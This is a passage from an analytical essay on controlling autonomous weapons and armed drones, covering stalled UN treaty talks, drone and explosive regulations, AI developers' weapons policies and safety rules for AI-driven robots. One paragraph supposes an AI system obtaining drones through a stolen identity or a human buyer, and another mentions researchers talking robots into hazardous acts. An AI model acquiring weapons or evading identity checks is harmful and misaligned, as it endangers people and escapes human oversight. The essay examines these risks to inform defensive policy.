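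Russia, the United States and Israel resisted, mainly because they didn't want the result to be legally binding, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Washington proposed that any negotiations take five years, and that France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

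*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the binding protocol had become a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

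They gave the expert group two years to do this and to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the members would decide at the end whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* (2026). ABC Color describes the outcome as formal negotiations, which sounds firmer than the agreed wording. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. That would require both Russia and the United States to stop objecting, since either can block it again in 2028.

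Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, negotiating bans outside the convention after it had failed to ban them. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine ban because they fear Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatize the weapons and close factories in the countries that joined, but the largest producers would probably stay out.

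On the podcast, Russell suggested a compromise in case the major powers refused a full ban. They could keep their autonomous tanks and submarines but ban small weapons aimed at people, perhaps those with a payload of less than five or 20 kilograms. An 1868 agreement made in St Petersburg similarly banned explosive projectiles of less than 400 grams. An inspector can easily weigh a drone, but its weight doesn't show whether a person or the drone itself chooses its targets. A ban on all small armed drones would be much easier to check, but neither Russia nor Ukraine could accept it during the war.

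A treaty would not bind a criminal or an AI system, so it could affect them only by limiting what they could buy, steal or receive from a state. According to Anews, the UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless governments prohibited them.

### Home-made weapons and mass production

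Scharre objected that a ban would do nothing about home-made weapons, and Russell agrees that nobody can stop people from making a few. In his May 2022 article *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell doubts that these would be very different from a few remotely piloted drones. He makes an exception for assassination, because a drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam or trace.

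He replies that a ban could still prevent mass production, and some arithmetic supports him. If three people in a garage could make ten weapons a day, they would need more than 27 years to make 100,000. Finishing in one year would take 28 garages and 84 people. If each member carried the 10 percent risk assumed earlier for smaller crews, the group would have about one chance in 7,000 of reaching the day of the attack. Anyone who wants that many weapons therefore has to get them from a factory.

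Factories already mass-produce most of the hardware for autonomous weapons. A ban on those weapons would still let Russia and Ukraine make millions of piloted drones, and anyone who later obtained a large stock would need only software to replace the pilots. Russell saw this danger and also wanted a rule requiring separate firing circuits in remotely piloted weapons. Without that rule, a ban would do much less to prevent the attack he fears most.

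Existing rules on arms sales have failed at least once. Russell cites a UN finding that non-state forces in Libya received Kargu drones and used them in 2020, despite an arms embargo. A ban could fail in the same way, but it would prohibit companies in member countries from making and advertising such weapons. Customs could also seize a shipment without proving where it was going. An armed group might still find a seller, though probably at a higher price and with more risk of discovery.

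### Controls on civilian drones and explosives

Many countries already require drones to broadcast an electronic identity. In the United States, the signal also gives the position of the drone and of its pilot or take-off point, so police can quickly find a hobbyist who flies too close to a stadium. But an attacker who builds his own drone can leave the transmitter out.

The signal can still help defenders, because a drone that doesn't broadcast it is more suspicious. Suppose again that one stray drone in 100,000 is armed. If 95 percent of harmless drones broadcast an identity and armed ones never do, about one silent drone in 5,000 is armed. In the earlier example of a drone over a crowd, leaving a silent drone alone would then cause 0.002 deaths on average and disabling it would cause 0.001, so the officer should disable it. If only half of harmless drones complied, silence would be only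 weak evidence that a drone was armed.

Software no-fly limits keep drones out of certain areas, such as those around airports. They mainly stop careless people, and they work only on drones whose makers include them. In January 2025 DJI replaced its automatic blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, saying pilots should be responsible for where they fly. A government that wants firm limits therefore has to require them by law.

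Russell recommends such limits, along with hardware kill switches and checks on buyers. A kill switch would let somebody disable a drone that the police had identified as dangerous, but a person who stole the means to use it could disable the drones of rescue teams and the police.

Checks on buyers work much better for bulk orders than for single drones. Suppose people in a country buy a million drones a year, one at a time, and ten of the buyers are planning attacks. A check that flags nine of them, but also 1 percent of honest buyers, would give the police about 10,000 names to search for the nine attackers. If there were only 2,000 bulk orders a year, the police could look into every one. Buyer checks could make it harder to collect thousands of drones, but they would rarely stop an assassin who wants only one, and they would not catch anyone who gets drones from a government.

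Identity checks on drone buyers might matter more if an AI system, rather than a person, wanted the drones. An AI system has no passport to show a shop, so it would have to use a stolen identity or find somebody to buy the drones for it. A check could therefore force it to involve a human witness, which it could otherwise avoid by using machines.

Explosives are easier to control than drones because far fewer people have a legitimate need for them. European Union law bars shops from selling certain explosive ingredients to the general public above set concentrations, and requires them to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. These rules apply whether the attacker plans to deliver the bomb by drone, truck or rucksack. They are probably the most useful pre-launch controls against a small group with no sponsor. They do little against a state agent or a militia with access to military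 explosives, and nothing against someone who only wants to use a drone to spy on or frighten people.

Kallenborn also wants to make such controls an international duty. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and he thinks the Council could extend it to drone swarms. The Council can bind countries that would never sign a treaty, but Russia and the United States both have a veto there too.

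### What AI developers forbid

Some principals might want a large AI model to help plan an attack or write software. The main developers forbid this. Anthropic's usage policy bars people from using its models to design or produce weapons, and OpenAI's bars using its models to develop or use weapons. But some companies have become more willing to work with armed forces. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses in January 2024. Google promised in its 2018 AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, but removed that promise in February 2025.

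In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over such limits. The department was already using Anthropic's model Claude and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued the government in March.

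OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement also ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons where the law or department policy required human control. This limit is narrower than Anthropic's because the government can change its own policy. The dispute suggests that one company's refusal can delay a powerful customer but not stop it if a competitor will accept weaker limits.

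Company rules are more effective against ordinary users. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and close accounts, but it can't do this for models that people have downloaded to their own computers. A small drone also doesn't need a large language model to recognise a person or a vehicle, so the rules may make an attack harder to plan but have little effect on the software in the drone. Russell wants professional societies to forbid their members to develop software that can choose to kill people. Such a rule might discourage engineers who would otherwise work for a weapons company, but it would hardly deter someone who has already joined a terrorist group.

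Developers have also begun to write safety rules for models that control robots. In January 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system that uses large AI models to give tasks to a group of office robots. Its rules forbid the models to choose tasks that involve people, animals or sharp objects. Because a model may misjudge a scene, the robots stop automatically if the force on their joints gets too high, and a person with an off switch keeps them in sight.

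These safeguards suit a laboratory whose staff want the robots to operate safely. The tests in which researchers talked robots into hazardous acts suggest that written rules alone are not enough, and an owner who wants to hurt somebody could remove the rules or ignore the off switch. Like Russell's separate firing circuit, force limits and off switches work whatever the software does. But unlike a weapon, a household robot has no separate firing mechanism to disconnect. It would hurt someone with the same arm it uses to unload the dishwasher, so its maker can limit the arm's strength but can't disconnect the arm without also stopping the robot from doing chores.
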